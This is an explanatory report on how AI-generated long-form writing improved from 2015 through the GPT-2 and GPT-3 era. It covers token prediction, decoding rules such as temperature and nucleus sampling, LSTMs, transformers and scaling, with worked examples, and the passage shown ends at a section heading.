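# How AI-generated long-form writing has improved since 2015, and what this shows about measuring capability gains

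## What is fluent long-form text, and how does a language model produce it?

AI-generated long-form writing is prose of a page or more produced with a language model, such as an article, essay or story. In 2015 the output of these models looked right for a phrase or a sentence. By the early 2020s they could stay on a topic for a page or more, and by 2026 systems built on them wrote stories of 100,000 words, as long as a novel. Researchers have tracked this progress with automatic scores, human readers and, lately, other language models. Much of the evidence comes from short passages, and how much a short or selected passage reveals about the model that wrote it depends partly on how the model produces text.

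### One token at a time

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. For Claude, the model family of the company Anthropic, a token covers about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities:

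P(w₁, w₂, w₃, …) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

The probability of each word depends on all the words before it, and this context grows with every word, so nobody has enough text to estimate the probabilities by counting. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, traces the oldest remedy to Andrey Markov, who in 1913 analysed Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* on the assumption that each term depends only on the few before it. This makes counting feasible but ignores the earlier context. Modern models replace counting with a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values. During training, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the values to make the actual next token more probable. Gundersen sees no conceptual difference in this method between a neural model of 2003 and today's largest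 ones. Companies now add further training, for instance on human preferences, but the finished model still writes one token at a time.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) divides a language model's writing process into four steps: the model scores every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text as input. Vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. With 50,000 to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens, so a model cannot rely on stored sentences. The process does not require a plan for the paragraph. A model can write an outline first, but it also generates the outline one token at a time, and the outline helps only because it becomes part of the input.

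### Decoding and temperature

Decoding is the rule by which the program chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. Suppose a story has reached the words "She opened the" and only four words could follow: *door*, *letter*, *window* and *sea*. Their raw scores, borrowed from a different worked example by Hydari and Iqbal, are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. To turn these scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score, which gives 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and divides each result by their sum, 19.13. *Door* gets 12.18 / 19.13, or about 64%.

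The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, here *door*. It is repeatable, and over a longer stretch it tends to produce repetitive text. The alternative is to draw at random according to the probabilities, so that *letter* comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides every score by T before the calculation above:

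p(word) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all words

| Temperature | *door* | *letter* | *window* | *sea* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A 1.9% chance of opening the sea looks harmless. But if every step carried such a tail, a page of 500 tokens would contain about ten choices of that kind at temperature 1, and about forty at temperature 2. Each of them then becomes input for everything after it. (Top-k and nucleus sampling, two common refinements, cut off the unlikely tail before the draw.)

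Temperature changes how the procedure explores a distribution that the model has already produced, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, so the model's scores stay the same. A dull or wild sample may therefore result as much from the temperature setting as from the model. Users do not always control this setting. In its *Claude Fable 5* model card, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lists 1.0 as the only temperature that this 2026 Anthropic model accepts. The same request can also produce different text on different runs, and Anthropic warns that this can happen even at temperature 0.

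### Why sentences come easily and whole stories do not

The context window is the stretch of earlier text that a model can use when it predicts the next token. Gundersen illustrates it with a window of two words and a sentence by Virginia Woolf, "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things." When the model predicts "upon", its input is "freedom depends", and it can no longer use "intellectual".

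Context windows have grown about a thousandfold since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 with a window of 1,024 tokens, little more than a page. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for its current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000. At 3.5 characters per token and about six characters per word, counting the space, a 100,000-word novel is about 170,000 tokens and fits into such a window several times over. But both companies cap a single reply at about 128,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, so a system has to write a novel of that length in instalments.

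A language model can predict most next tokens from a short stretch of the preceding text, even when its context window holds much more. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three open models only the last 32 tokens of a document, then lengthened the stretch until the model predicted the real next token with a clear lead over its second choice. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, including government reports and book chapters, 75–80% of the tokens needed no more than the preceding 96, about a short paragraph. This figure somewhat overstates how often a short context is enough, because the researchers counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently when it had the full text. Short contexts were enough less often when they measured how much text the model needed to reproduce its whole set of probabilities for the next token.

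Other measurements qualify this picture. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran three long-context models on six books, doubling the context step by step. At each doubling, roughly 40–55% of tokens became more probable, especially nouns and adjectives, which is far more than a handful of plot points. But nearly as many tokens became less probable, and the net gain was tiny. For one model, going from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens of context raised the typical probability of the correct token from about 12% to 13%. In an older experiment, *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found that context more than 2,000 tokens back helped with only a small set of tokens, such as names that the model could copy. It helped most in novels. Shuffling the distant words made no notable difference to the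 overall score, so the model was probably picking up which words appeared far back, but little of what they meant together.

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, 2016) proved that if the past of a sequence carries at most I units of information about its future, a predictor that uses only the latest I/ε items comes within an average error of ε of the best predictor that uses the entire past. For a process that moves among 1,000 hidden states, I is at most log 1,000, or about 7, so the last 70 items are enough for an error of 0.1, given enough data to learn from. Nobody knows the value of I for English prose. But the theorem limits only the average error, and training a language model also rewards average accuracy over all tokens, so a model can score well while badly predicting the rare tokens that depend on text much earlier.

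Much of a story depends on those rare tokens. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) notes that a sentence at the start of a novel may be the key to a turn of events 800 pages later. Such links are also harder to learn than grammar. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) splits prediction into a linguistic part, which documents largely share, and a context part, which is specific to each document. The model can learn verb endings and commas from every text in its training data, but if a character's husband drowned in the spring, that fact belongs to one story, and the model has to take it from the context window as it writes.

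The loop also creates a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias. In training, the model continues text by human writers, but in use it increasingly continues its own. It bases later choices on any early mistake, so errors can compound. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, an overview from the GPT-2 period, reports that the model's quality fell sharply after a certain length, though it notes that this observation was anecdotal. Current models rarely collapse into broken grammar in this way, but they can still treat a wrong fact on page 3 as established on page 30.

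### Four meanings of "good writing"

Consider this invented passage:

> Marta had lived alone in the farmhouse since her husband drowned in the spring. Each evening she lit the stove, locked the back door and listened to the wind come in off the lake. By nine the house was warm, and she carried a cup of tea up to her husband, who was reading in bed.

The passage is fluent because every sentence is natural, grammatical English. It is also locally coherent, meaning that neighbouring sentences fit together. It moves from a woman alone to her evening routine, then to the warm house that the routine leads to. But it lacks global coherence, which means keeping the subject, facts and structure consistent throughout the text. The husband is dead in the first sentence and reading in the third. Deleting the first sentence would remove the contradiction, even with the rest unchanged. A longer text might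 also resolve it, if Marta turned out to have remarried or to be seeing ghosts.

Literary quality is a separate matter that covers style, originality, feeling and whether the piece is worth reading. A story can keep its facts consistent and still bore its readers, and a good story may break the rules of grammar on purpose. Readers also disagree far more about quality than about whether a story contradicts itself. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains conflicting verdicts on AI creative writing partly by differences between the readers.

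Researchers try to keep these properties apart. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on decoding, has human raters judge fluency by grammar and naturalness alone, so that simple English scores as well as complex English. The raters judge separately whether the text feels like one consistent story. Automatic measures are worse at separating these properties. *The Reader is the Metric* computes local coherence as the average similarity of adjacent sentences, and one of its global measures as the average similarity of topic between all pairs of sections. Marta's story would score well on both, because its topic stays the same even though the husband is dead in one part and alive in another. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added contradictions to passages of 100 to 400 words. They found that perplexity, a score based on how well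 a model predicts a text, changed in much the same way as it did for harmless paraphrases.

### A scale of lengths

A reader can judge fluency from one sentence and local coherence from two. Global coherence gets harder to maintain as the text gets longer, because each new sentence has to be consistent with all the earlier ones. The rest of this report uses five text lengths as a scale. The counts below assume 20 words per sentence.

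| Length | Words | Sentences | Neighbouring pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paragraph | 100 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Page | 500 | 25 | 24 | 300 |
| Story | 10,000 | 500 | 499 | 124,750 |
| Novel | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,999 | 12,497,500 |

From a page to a novel, the number of neighbouring pairs grows about 200-fold and the number of all pairs about 40,000-fold. The last column counts the places where a contradiction could arise. It doesn't predict how many will, because most sentences in a novel are unrelated. In practice, errors increase more slowly than the number of all pairs. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that, for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, the number of errors flagged by a model judge (a language model used to score other models' writing) rises roughly in proportion to length.

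Longer stories are also harder to check. According to the same work, when such a judge reads an entire story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story's length, because it cannot list them all. A low count for a novel may then mean either that the novel is consistent or that the judge left many contradictions out.

A language model may write sentences that need no editing and pages that are coherent, but a novel in which a character who has drowned later appears alive with no explanation. How good its writing is therefore depends on the length of the text being judged.

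## What could language models write between 2015 and 2018?

On 21 May 2015, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a blog post called *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, with samples from small language models he had trained on Shakespeare, Wikipedia and computer code. The post came with free software, so anyone with a large text file could try the same thing. Each token was a single letter, space or punctuation mark, so the models had to learn spelling as well as grammar.

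### A memory of fixed size

A recurrent network reads a text token by token and carries forward a list of numbers called the hidden state. Everything it can use from the earlier text has to be in that list. At each step the network combines the old state with the new character:

hₜ = tanh(W_hh · hₜ₋₁ + W_xh · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current character in numerical form, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous character, and the two W's are tables of numbers that training adjusts. The tanh function keeps each value in the new state between −1 and 1. Multiplying the new state by a third table gives a score for every possible next character.

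Karpathy uses the word "hello" to show why the network needs a state. After the first *l* the network should predict another *l*, and after the second it should predict *o*. The input is the same letter both times, so the network can get both right only if its state differs.

The network's state is the same size after ten characters as after ten thousand. For Shakespeare, Karpathy used 512 numbers in each of three layers. Every new character changes those numbers, and the influence of older characters fades. In a simplified network whose state is a single number that keeps 90% of its value at each step, a letter's contribution falls to 35% after 10 characters and to 0.5% after 50 characters, which is about eight words of English.

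All of Karpathy's experiments used a refinement called long short-term memory, or LSTM, which dates from 1997. An LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell state, and controls it with gates. These are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

The forget gate, fₜ, sets how much of each old number stays. The input gate, iₜ, sets how much of a new value, gₜ, the network adds. An output gate sets how much of the cell state affects the next prediction. With a forget gate of 0.99, 61% of a stored value remains after 50 steps and 13% after 200. A forget gate very close to 1 lets a cell hold a value almost unchanged, for example to mark that a quotation is still open. Karpathy found a cell that did this, although nobody had programmed it to. He could interpret only about 5% of the cells and called such readings "slightly hand-wavy".

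Gates slow the fading, but the network still has to learn what to keep, and training did little to teach it this over long distances. Karpathy trained one model on stretches of 100 characters, about 17 words. When the model made a wrong prediction, the correction could not reach further back than that. Ross Goodwin (2016), a graduate student at New York University who adopted the software, quotes a warning from its documentation that a model might not find links longer than the training stretch. A larger state would hold more, but doubling its size roughly quadruples the computation at each step.

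### From letter soup to Shakespeare

Karpathy also trained an LSTM on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and printed samples as the training went on:

| Training steps | Words from the sample | What the model had picked up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | "tyntd-iafhatawiaoihrdemot" | Spaces between groups of letters |
| 500 | "He stutn co des" | The shortest common words |
| 700 | "Aftair fall unsuch that the hall" | More English-looking words |
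| 2,000 | "Why do what that day," replied Natasha | Mostly correct spelling, quotation marks, names |

The model learned short-range patterns first. Themes that span many words, Karpathy observed, began to emerge only much later.

After a few hours of training on Shakespeare's complete works, 4.4 million characters, Karpathy's model produced pages that looked like a play, with speakers' names in capitals and lines of about the right length. "They are away this miseries, produced upon my soul" sounds like verse but is not grammatical. The speakers do not answer one another, and one short scene includes Pandarus, Duke Vincentio and Viola, who are from three different plays. Karpathy joked that he could barely tell the samples from real Shakespeare, which they resembled in vocabulary, layout and the rhythm of their phrases.

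The Wikipedia model, which trained overnight on 96 million characters, wrote about an emperor who travelled back to "Antioch, Perth". It invented a web address and produced section headings, lists of links and correctly paired brackets. Sometimes it switched to the markup that stores a Wikipedia page, with a made-up date and page number, and closed every tag in the right order.

Karpathy's largest test used 474 million characters of C, the programming language of the Linux operating system. The output was neatly indented, with matching brackets and comments in plausible places. Its mistakes involved details from earlier in the text. The model used variables it had never defined and declared others it never used. Two functions began with the word *void*, which means they return no value, but ended by returning one. In a similar experiment with a mathematics textbook, a model opened a proof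 and closed it as a lemma. Karpathy blamed the distance between the opening and closing commands, and noted that larger and better models made fewer such mistakes.

In the C samples, the model often began a new file with an almost perfect copy of the standard software licence, a long passage found at the top of many Linux files. It had memorised this text, which appeared many times in its training data, but a reader who saw only this passage would think the model could write competent legal English.

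### Shakespeare by counting

Two days after Karpathy's post, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg tried to match the Shakespeare samples without a neural network. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, he used about 30 lines of Python and the same Shakespeare file. His program counts how often each character follows each run of *n* characters in the file. To write, it looks up the last *n* characters of its own text and draws the next one in proportion to the counts. The program applies Markov's 1913 method to letters.

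With four characters of history (*n* = 4), the program finds that *w* follows "ello" 82% of the time, as in "fellow", and that *t* always follows "Firs". Its output is gibberish with two characters of history, starts to resemble English with four, and with ten includes lines such as "I laugh to see your beard!" Goldberg judged the versions with seven and ten characters to be about as good as Karpathy's examples. Yet the program has no state, and even at *n* = 10 it can use only the last ten characters, or about two short words.

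The Shakespeare samples were therefore weak evidence that an LSTM had a useful memory, since a program without one could produce text that seemed as good. Goldberg thought most readers had been impressed for the wrong reasons. The C code impressed him because an opening bracket can come hundreds of characters before its closing bracket, and a program that uses only the last 20 characters cannot keep track of whether it is still open.

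Goldberg also had his program generate C code. With ten characters of history, the output was "pretty much junk". With 20, it read well for a few lines but left brackets open and lost the indentation. He used only 6 million characters of code, far fewer than Karpathy. More text would have improved his counts, but the program still could not have taken account of a bracket 300 characters back. He could have added a bracket counter by hand, whereas the LSTM had learned to track brackets from the raw text.

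His praise depended on the examples not being "cherry-picked". Karpathy had chosen the excerpts in his post for their entertainment value, but he had also linked to 100,000 characters of generated Shakespeare and a million of generated C code, so readers could check whether the brackets usually matched. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (June 2015) made this kind of analysis more systematic by sorting a network's errors into types. It cites a 2013 study that had already examined how character-level models close parentheses.

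Goodwin had also been "somewhat underwhelmed" when he first read Karpathy's post, for much the same reason as Goldberg. He changed his mind after training his own networks on New York University's supercomputers, because their output struck him as original. A counting program with a long history tends to copy its source, because most long runs of characters occur only once in the training text and so have only one possible continuation. Goodwin's LSTM did not seem to copy in this way.

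Goodwin was building a camera that described its pictures in verse. He started each poem with a caption of the image, but after a few lines the language had strayed far from it. He therefore gave the model the same caption repeatedly, at different temperatures, and joined the results. The longer poems seemed more cohesive than anything he had made with a computer before, but they stayed on their subject because of his procedure rather than the model.

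### *Sunspring*, a script that needed actors

In 2016 Goodwin and the film-maker Oscar Sharp entered a 48-hour film contest at the Sci-Fi London festival with a script written by an LSTM. Arthur I. Miller describes the production in Nautilus' *Best Screenplay Goes to the Algorithms*. Goodwin trained Karpathy's software on science fiction screenplays from the 1980s and 1990s and on television series such as *Star Trek* and *The X-Files*. Sharp assigned the roles at random, and the actors spoke the lines as the model wrote them. Sharp cut some lines to meet the time limit and dropped one scene because it required a truck, but did not edit the script for consistency.

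One stage direction read, "He is standing in the stars and sitting on the floor." Nobody can stand and sit at once, so Sharp turned it into a dream sequence. Another had a character "taking his eyes from his mouth", and in the film he spits out an eyeball. FlowingData's *Sci fi short film scripted by machine learning algorithm* (2016) includes Goodwin's account of a third direction, which told the character played by Thomas Middleditch to pull the camera. The film then reveals that he is holding nothing, an idea Goodwin credited to the production team.

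*Sunspring* reached the festival's top ten. In *Sunspring Review*, Dylan Brethour (2016) called it "surreal and occasionally hilarious". Miller found a story of love, despair and murder in it, and wrote that the actors made the lines make sense "even if the script itself does not". The film is therefore poor evidence of what the model could do, because delivery, costumes and music supplied motives and connections that the script lacked, and viewers are used to filling gaps in film dialogue. Miller suspected that they would have less patience with prose. Goodwin did not see the script's reliance on its actors as a defect, because he thought that actors and readers always have to provide the meaning.

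Goodwin later published a machine-written book, *1 the Road*. He drove from New York to New Orleans with a text generator connected to a camera, a microphone, a GPS unit and a clock. The book opens, "It was 9:17 in the morning and the house was heavy." Its length is little evidence of global coherence, because the route and the clock gave the text an order that the model did not have to maintain.

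### How far back an LSTM could use

Samples can suggest that a model loses track of earlier text, but they don't show at what distance. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured this directly in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They trained one strong word-level LSTM on *Wall Street Journal* articles and another on Wikipedia. Then they altered the earlier part of real text in various ways and recorded how much each model's perplexity rose, which shows how much worse it predicted the next word.

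| Change to the earlier text | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|
| Cut everything more than 150 words back (news) or 250 words back (Wikipedia) | Perplexity rises by about 1% |
| Shuffle a 20-word stretch that lies more than 20 words back | Very little |
| Shuffle or reverse everything more than 50 words back | None that they could detect |
| Replace the distant words with unrelated text | Clearly worse |

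The LSTM used about the previous 200 words on average, or roughly two paragraphs. Changing the network's size and other settings affected its overall score but not this distance. The distance did vary with the word being predicted. The model needed only the last ten words to predict words such as "the", but text more than 200 words back still improved its predictions of rare words.

Beyond the most recent 50 words, the LSTM still used which words had appeared, but not their order. In the story of Marta, "drowned" comes about 40 words before her husband reappears with his book. If two more sentences separated them, the model could still use *husband*, *drowned* and *lake* to choose suitable vocabulary, but "her husband drowned" and "drowned her husband" would have much the same effect on its predictions. Such a model can stay on the topic of a story while contradicting its events.

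Khandelwal and colleagues also looked at words that the model could have copied from earlier in the text, such as names. If a word had last appeared more than 50 words back, deleting its earlier occurrences raised perplexity by only 2%, while deleting all of the distant text raised it by 12%. The model was apparently guessing the word from the general topic. If the word had appeared within the last 50 words, deleting its earlier occurrences mattered more, raising perplexity by almost 9%, compared with about 3.5% for deleting the distant text.

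An add-on called a neural cache stored earlier words and made them easier to copy. It helped most with words that had appeared only far back in the text. Without the cache, perplexity on those words was 28% higher for news and 53% higher for Wikipedia, so the distant text contained useful information that the LSTM's own state had not preserved. But the cache worsened predictions of words that had not appeared before.

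The researchers damaged the text only during testing, so the model had never trained on such input, and the measured harm is an upper limit. This strengthens the finding about word order, because even a model not trained on shuffled text was unaffected by distant shuffling, but it makes the figure of 200 words less certain. When the researchers cut the context to 13 words, perplexity rose by 25%. They cite another team's LSTM, trained with only 13 words of context, that came within about 8% of the full-context score. Both experiments measured how well models predicted human text, where exposure bias plays no part.

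### A premise first, then a story

By 2018 neural networks handled sentences well, but Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) wrote in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* that "accurately modeling several paragraphs is an open problem". The three Facebook researchers collected 303,358 short stories from three years of posts on WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where one user posts a premise and others write stories for it. The stories averaged about 735 words. The dataset became a common benchmark, and other researchers later used it to compare Fan and colleagues' system with GPT-2.

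Their system used one language model to write a premise of a sentence or so and a second to write a story with that premise as part of its input. The premise was available at every step of the story, whereas Goodwin had kept his poems on topic by feeding in the caption repeatedly. For the story model, Fan and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a convolutional one, which processes all positions of a training text in parallel. They added self-attention, which gives the network direct access to any earlier word, so it no longer has to compress the earlier text into one state.

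At first the story model made little use of the premise, because it could score fairly well using only the nearest words. To counter this, the researchers trained one story model, froze it, and trained a second on top of it. The second could improve the result only by learning what the first had missed. In a story for the premise "Gates of Hell", the first model supplied mainly common words and punctuation, and the second added rarer words such as "horned" and "robe".

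Fan and colleagues then ran two tests with human judges. In the first, judges tried to match three stories to their three premises, all in shuffled order. The second model raised their accuracy by 7%. In the other test, five judges voted on each of 400 pairs of stories without knowing which system had written which. One story in each pair came from the two-stage system and the other from a language model that wrote without a premise. The two-stage system won 67% of the votes.

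This two-to-one preference is good evidence that the new system wrote more appealing passages than the old one. It does not show how much the premise helped, because the two-stage system also used a different and larger network. It also does not show how close either system came to human writing, because the comparison included no human stories. The researchers limited the generated stories to 150 words "to ease human evaluation". That is about a fifth of the length of the average story in the dataset, and most of it lies within the range that Khandelwal and colleagues had measured for an LSTM. The judges therefore could not assess whether either system could keep a story's facts consistent for a page or bring it to an ending.

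Some failures appeared within 150 words. The language model without a premise began one story with an accountant who "had to be the next president", and soon switched from *he* to *I*. The two-stage system kept to its subject better. Given the premise "The silence before the storm comes", it wrote about a crying woman in the grass as the rain approaches. But within a few sentences her hands, fingers and lips are all shaking, some of them more than once, and she stares at the sky with her eyes closed. Fan and colleagues listed such repetition among the system's main weaknesses. They explained that at many steps the model drew mostly on what it had just written, even though self-attention gave it access to the whole story.

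## Why did texts hold together for longer between 2019 and 2022?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening a user gave it. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, presented hand-chosen samples that "show coherence over a page or more of text". A year earlier, Fan and colleagues had stopped their stories at 150 words. The announcement also listed failures, including repetitive text, unnatural changes of topic and impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

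Texts held together for longer in these years because a new network design gave models direct access to earlier words, developers trained larger models on more data, and researchers found better rules for choosing tokens.

### Attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the new design, the transformer, for machine translation. It relies on attention, a calculation that draws on all earlier tokens at once, rather than on a running state that must hold everything the network can use.

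For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers. The query represents the kind of information that would help at this position, the key represents the kind of information the token offers, and the value carries the information itself. To process the latest token, the network compares its query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high total means a good match. The network turns these scores into weights that sum to 1 and adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

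Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax is the calculation that turned the scores of *door* and *letter* into probabilities in the earlier example. Dividing by √d before applying softmax keeps the scores from becoming too large when each key has many entries.

Suppose a model is continuing the story of Marta, whose husband drowned in the spring, and has just written "her husband". In this invented example, each key has four entries, and the query's scores are 6 for *drowned*, 4 for *lake* and 0 for *stove*. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 3, 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, so most of the information added in this step comes from *drowned*. The network reaches that word in one step whether it is 40 or 400 tokens back, whereas an LSTM would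 have to carry the information through 40 or 400 updates of its state. Vaswani and colleagues expected such short paths to make links between distant words easier to learn.

The formula ignores word order, so the network adds a code to each token that marks its position. During training, a mask gives all later tokens a weight of zero, because otherwise the model could copy the next word instead of learning to predict it. Each layer also runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, since a single weighted average would blur information from different places. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers.

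A model can attend only to text within its context window. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens, twice as many as its predecessor's, and GPT-3's held 2,048. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, GPT-2's window held about 720 words and GPT-3's about 1,450. By the third page of Marta's story, GPT-2's input would no longer have included the sentence about the drowning. A larger window required much more computation, because the model compares each token's query with every earlier key, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

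Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs on the same data and context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers but did worse on later tokens. This fits the limit of roughly 200 words that Khandelwal and colleagues had measured for an LSTM, and it is the most direct evidence that attention helped models use earlier text. However, the models were predicting human writing rather than writing their own, and Sun and colleagues found that models can have access to distant text without making good use of it.

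### More parameters and more text

Attention also made it practical to train larger models. A recurrent network has to process a text one token at a time, but a transformer can process all the positions at once during training, which suits the parallel hardware that AI developers use.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 117 million | Under 4 GB | 512 tokens |
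| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB | 1,024 tokens |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 2,048 tokens |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model and its dataset were both about a hundred times larger than those used for GPT-2. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

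The training text also changed. Most earlier language models had learned from a single source, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the more varied text used to train GPT-2. To avoid the gibberish that fills much of the web, the researchers collected only pages that Reddit users had linked to, and only if the link had earned at least three points from other users. This left about eight million documents. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard prediction datasets, and its score was still improving when training stopped.

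Reddit links could not supply enough text for GPT-3, so Brown and colleagues turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by removing near-duplicates and favouring pages that resembled their better sources. They added Wikipedia, a larger collection of Reddit-linked pages and two sets of books totalling 67 billion tokens. They drew more heavily on the sources they thought best, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

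Kaplan and colleagues had given OpenAI a reason to expect that size would pay. They measured a model's loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the correct next token). With enough training text, the loss fell smoothly as the number of parameters, N, increased:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Going from 1.5 billion to 175 billion cuts it from 2.30 to 1.60, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 10% to 20%. The 1.60 figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, but Brown and colleagues found that the loss of their much larger models stayed close to a similar trend. But the formula gives an average over all tokens, so it cannot show whether a larger model has improved at punctuation or at plot.

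### Why the likeliest words make bad text

A better model can still write badly if the decoding rule is poor. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes that speak perfect English. They first used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and extends the ones with the highest total probability. The model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they instead drew each token at random from the model's full probability distribution, it wrote about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and their "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". They called such failures degeneration.

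The loops come from feedback. Once a phrase has appeared, the model assigns it a higher probability of appearing again, and each repetition raises that probability further. A rule that always favours likely words therefore keeps the model repeating the phrase. Human writers regularly choose less likely words. Text made up of only the most predictable words would tell readers very little, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people depart from them to avoid stating the obvious.

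The nonsense comes from unlikely tokens. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and at most steps tens of thousands of them are poor choices with tiny probabilities. The model's estimates of these probabilities are unreliable, and together they add up to a small chance of picking a poor token. Because that chance recurs at every step, a senseless word soon appears in the text.

Two decoding rules remove this tail before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 100%. Suppose a model has written "Marta poured the" and only six words can follow:

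| Rule | *tea* | *coffee* | *milk* | *wine* | *sand* | *Tuesday* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 40% | 24% | 16% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 43.5% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 0 | 0 |

With k = 3, the program keeps *tea*, *coffee* and *milk*, which hold 80% of the probability, and divides each share by 0.8. For nucleus sampling, it adds up the shares starting with the most likely word, which gives running totals of 40%, 64%, 80% and 92%. The total passes 90% at *wine*, so the program keeps four words and divides their shares by 0.92. Both rules exclude *sand* and *Tuesday*, but top-k also excludes *wine*, which is a good word.

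The difference between nucleus and top-k sampling matters because some positions in a text have many more plausible next words than others. After "Once upon a", the word *time* might have 97% of the probability. A nucleus with a threshold of 0.9 then contains only *time*, while top-k with k = 3 also includes two worse candidates. After "She looked at the", hundreds of nouns would fit, and a small k makes the text bland. Holtzman and colleagues report that the nucleus usually contains between one and about a thousand tokens.

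The researchers generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each rule and counted those that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. They also used the model that had written the passages to measure their perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Lower is not better here, because a good rule should produce text about as predictable as human text.

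| Source of the text | Ends in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Full distribution | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.8 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Moving away from greedy decoding made a very large difference, while nucleus sampling had only a small advantage over top-k with a large k. Nucleus sampling also scored highest on a measure that combines human ratings with diversity, at 0.97 against 0.94 for k = 640. To calculate this score, the researchers had to mix a tenth of the full distribution back in, so the raters saw slightly different text from what the two sampling methods normally produce.

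*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why excluding low-probability tokens works. If a model never overestimates a token's probability by more than a certain amount, any token whose estimate exceeds that amount must have some real chance of coming next. A suitable threshold can therefore exclude every impossible token. But this guarantees only that each next word is possible, so the story can still contradict itself, for example by describing Marta's dead husband reading in bed.

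Stories from the period show the same limit. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) reports that nucleus sampling gave vivid, dramatic stories that crammed in too many topics or suddenly changed subject. With top-k sampling at k = 40, some stories stayed on topic for several paragraphs but were dull, while others were dreamlike or unintelligible. These observations come from the researchers' own informal reading of samples, but they suggest that better decoding improved sentences more than whole stories.

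### A small GPT-2 against the story model of 2018

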